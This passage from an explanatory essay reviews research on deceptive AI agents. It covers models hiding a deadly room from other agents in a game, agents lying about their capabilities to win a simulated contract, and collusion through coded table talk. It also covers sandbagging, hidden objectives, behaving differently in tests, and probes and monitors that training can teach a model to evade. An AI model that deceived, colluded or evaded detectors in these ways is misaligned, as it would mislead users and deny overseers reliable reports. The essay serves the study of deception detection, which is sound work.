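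If all four agents avoid the death room, they can earn at most 6 in total, an average of 1.5 each. If one walks into it, the other three can each have a room to themselves and get 2. Another agent's mistake therefore raises the informed agent's payoff by 0.5 on average and lowers the victim's by 2.5.

Each model was the informed agent in 49 games. Overall, the informed agents behaved deceptively in 73 percent of games. The rate for individual models ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest than the less capable ones.

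Silence counts as deception in these figures. The prompt described the information as secret and instructed agents to maximise their scores, so a silent agent was arguably just playing the game. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 actively proposed the death room to another agent in 90 and 82 percent of their games, respectively.

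Honest agents had trouble convincing others. When the informed agent openly named the death room, someone still entered it in 81 percent of games, compared with 95 percent of the other games. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those that did not. Their doubts are understandable, because the warning was cheap talk and an agent that wanted a room to itself had a good reason to call it deadly.

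In a second version, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 90 percent to zero. The agents believed honest warnings, and someone entered the death room in only one of 229 honest games. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived others in most games, and in 39 games the informed agent denied knowing anything.

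Nobody in this game could prove a warning, so the unraveling argument, that agents disclose what they can prove because others would read silence as bad news, does not strictly apply. Agents still seem to have pressed each other for the information once they knew it existed.

### Misstating abilities to win a contract

Agents can deceive each other through false statements as well as secrecy. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) collected 20,428 cases, across nine models and six games, in which models announced one action to other agents and then took another. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, described agents built on Chinese models that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender, then lied more when they could try again.

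That story comes from an experiment in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which also tested American models and found similar results. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of what it can do. A client, played by GPT-4o, picks a winner from their public statements alone. A second copy of GPT-4o sees everything and counts the false claims. After a round of bidding, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its instructions once. The table shows results for agents given neither permission to deceive nor instructions to be honest.

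| Model | Bids won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |

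Nearly all the agents lied from the start but still lost. After one revision they lied somewhat more and won several times as often, so they probably also became more persuasive in ways these measures don't capture.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues does not support their conclusion that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, because it allows only one revision and never tests whether honest newcomers could do better in a population of deceivers. They also argue that deceptive strategies carry over to new tasks better than honest ones. With two of the models, agents guided towards deception won every bid in nine new scenarios, while Qwen guided towards honesty won 67 percent. But the agents guided towards honesty were not honest, since by the paper's count Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after that guidance, compared with about 3.7 after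 unguided revision.

The result is convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that agents quickly learned to win with false claims when the client could not check any claim or remember who had lied before. Agents have also misled people outside simulations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that one agent invented online identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code.

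### Reading what a model writes, or what happens inside it

A *black-box* detector uses only a model's outputs, while a *white-box* detector also uses the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer. The usual white-box tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns which patterns of activations accompany lies.

As language models get larger, it seems to become harder to tell from their outputs that they are hiding something. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars, then tried to identify those models from their short stories on unrelated subjects. Classifiers identified models retrained to hide their knowledge more than 95 percent of the time, because retraining had made their writing repetitive and less fluent. Classifiers did much worse with models that had only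 been instructed to hide it. They were right at most 73 percent of the time for models with around 8 billion parameters, and did no better than guessing for models above 70 billion. Ten computer science students, tested on a small model, were right 64 percent of the time about instructed concealment. The test is hard because the stories contain no lies, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding faces much the same problem.

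Probes have shown the opposite trend. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labeled by whether the model said something it should have known was false, and trained probes on them. They then tested the probes on agents that were doing a normal computer task while secretly pursuing a different one. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", which the probe scored.

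The accuracy figures are *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50 percent. In one set of tests, the best probe reached 98.7 percent and the best black-box monitor 97.7 percent. The gap was wider when false alarms were held at 1 percent. At that rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the secret steps than a strong black-box monitor. Probes were much less accurate on the smallest models in each family. The comparison somewhat favours probes, because the monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning.

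Telling a model to hide its lie may not stop a probe from detecting it. In *Rift* (2026), models invented lies and then had to make them sound so natural that the user would never suspect them. A measure based on the models' activations still separated every lie from the truth.

White-box methods can also catch agents that deceive as a group. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes a project led by Aaron Rose, published as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. In one test, an agent counts cards at blackjack and tells a partner when to bet high, using a prearranged code that sounds to outsiders like ordinary table talk.

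The researchers trained a probe on each agent's activations and combined the scores across the group, for example by checking whether some agents stood apart from the rest. Although they had trained the probes on a very different kind of interaction, the best method for each of four model families reached an AUROC of 99 to 100 percent on the card game. A language model that read the conversation could not tell colluding games from honest ones. When the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every player. The probes were less reliable on other kinds of collusion.

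### Searching for a planted objective

In these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the systems that grade AI answers in training, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the Deception Team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, cites that failure as evidence against relying on a model's outputs alone.

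*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later found weaknesses in white-box methods too. One team prepared models that deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify them. Probes clearly flagged one of these models, Cedar. On another, Oak, they indicated no more deception when the model was underperforming than when a password had restored its full ability. The auditors could not tell which readings to trust, which made their predictions less accurate. Training the models under audit to do their best restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which could then appear to have been underperforming on purpose.

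Testing lie detectors on models trained to deceive creates a further problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to deny a goal may not believe it has the goal. Its denial is then not a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it. Probes performed poorly in their tests of models with hidden goals.

*Telling FIBS* studied seven of those models again and added an eighth. Its probes had an AUROC of at least 90 percent on five of the eight, 81 and 83 percent on two others, and 63 percent on the last, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true of one and false of the other. No one reading the text could have told the models apart, but a probe separated them with a score of 99.5 percent.

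A much simpler method did just as well as the probe overall on the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit a lie, even if it then denied lying. The median AUROC was 91.3 percent for this method and 90.8 percent for the probe. The models were therefore doing little to hide their lies, and a better deceiver might have defeated both methods.

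The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but treated users of the free service normally. With business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers. If 100 of 1,000 denials were lies, 84 percent of the probe's accusations would be correct, compared with 12 percent for people of average ability. With free users, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the model's denials of the same goal. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An inspector who tested only the free version would therefore have cleared the model. Similarly, an agent that sincerely means to cooperate can pass inspection and later defect.

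### What training against a detector selects

Once developers have a detector, they may want to penalise models for the deception it finds. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 answers and the detector catches 36 of the lies. After developers train the model with this penalty, the detector flags only 4 answers. The model may now lie only four or five times, or it may still lie 40 times but in ways the detector usually misses. The detector gives the same reading in both cases, so developers need another way to find out which answers are true. The miss rate is again unknown, and training can now raise it.

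*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in an experiment where the truth was known. A probe screened answers before simulated graders compared them. A careful grader handled the flagged answers and usually rejected lies. A cheap grader handled the rest and preferred a lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time. Training on these judgments therefore encouraged models to be honest if the probe would catch a lie, and to lie if it would not.

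The researchers set the probe to catch 99 percent of the lies in their original data. After training, undetected lies made up 34 percent of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 percent from one with 405 billion. If the models had kept telling the original kinds of lie, at most 1 percent of their answers would have been undetected lies, even if they had lied every time, so training must have shifted them towards answers that the probe misclassified. The larger models were still more honest, which is a hopeful trend. But when the probe was trained on a different kind of conversation, it flagged too many honest answers to be practical.

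Penalties applied directly during training have also had mixed results. As the same paper notes, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2026 that penalties from a probe could lead to concealment, as penalties from a monitor of written reasoning do. A large enough penalty could prevent the concealment, as could keeping the model close enough to its original behaviour.

Developers can also train for honesty without using a detector to assign penalties. In a version of the death-room game with a smaller model, the informed agent deceived others in 86 percent of games before it was trained on honest answers in other settings, and in 6 percent afterward. Casey and colleagues knew which room was the death room and had other models classify the agent's messages, so a model that had only learned to evade one probe would still have been counted as deceptive. Honesty made the agent less successful.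 It had a food room to itself in 37 percent of games, down from 80 percent.

Even this kind of test can mislead if a model behaves well only in situations it classifies as tests. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. Suppose a model lies in 10 percent of real cases, but recognises four tests in five and is honest in those. Tests will show it lying only 2 percent of the time. Recognition can also make tests overstate lying, because a model that treats the death-room game as just a game may lie more freely in it than it would to a customer.

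### Whether mitigation produces better deceivers

In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) expect efforts against deception to backfire. They argue that each countermeasure selects for models that deceive more covertly, so work on making AI honest speeds up the arms race. They call this the Cyclic Dilemma. They add that deception is so closely tied to intelligence that developers cannot remove it without damaging a model's abilities.

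FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that models will have difficulty evading white-box detectors, for two reasons. First, a model uses its internal representations for everything it does, so suppressing or replacing them tends to make it less capable. Second, ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs, which puts less pressure on its activations. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, the first reason is that the effective cost of deception is high for a neural network monitored by a probe.

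The survey is right that the selection effect exists, since models in the grading experiment told far more undetected lies after training than the probe's original accuracy would have allowed. But its stronger claim that mitigation inevitably produces better deception does not fit the evidence. Undetected lying fell as model size increased, Taufeeque and colleagues found conditions that prevented concealment, and the model trained for honesty lost no more skill in the death-room game than honesty itself would explain.

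FAR.AI's case also has gaps, because its own researchers produced much of the supporting evidence and its second reason applies only when nobody trains a model against the probe. Other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors when training rewards them for it. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers discussed what studies of deception detectors should have to show. They considered robustness to training against the detector important, but too large an open question to expect every new study to address.

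Black-box monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, but *Telling FIBS* notes that models are becoming more capable without writing it out. If detection comes to depend on activations, it will favour whoever can run the model on their own hardware. A developer can probe its own model, and anyone can probe a model with public weights. Rose could probe Bill's agent only if he gave her its weights or let someone they both trust run the probe for her. Having the weights could also show her how to exploit the agent.
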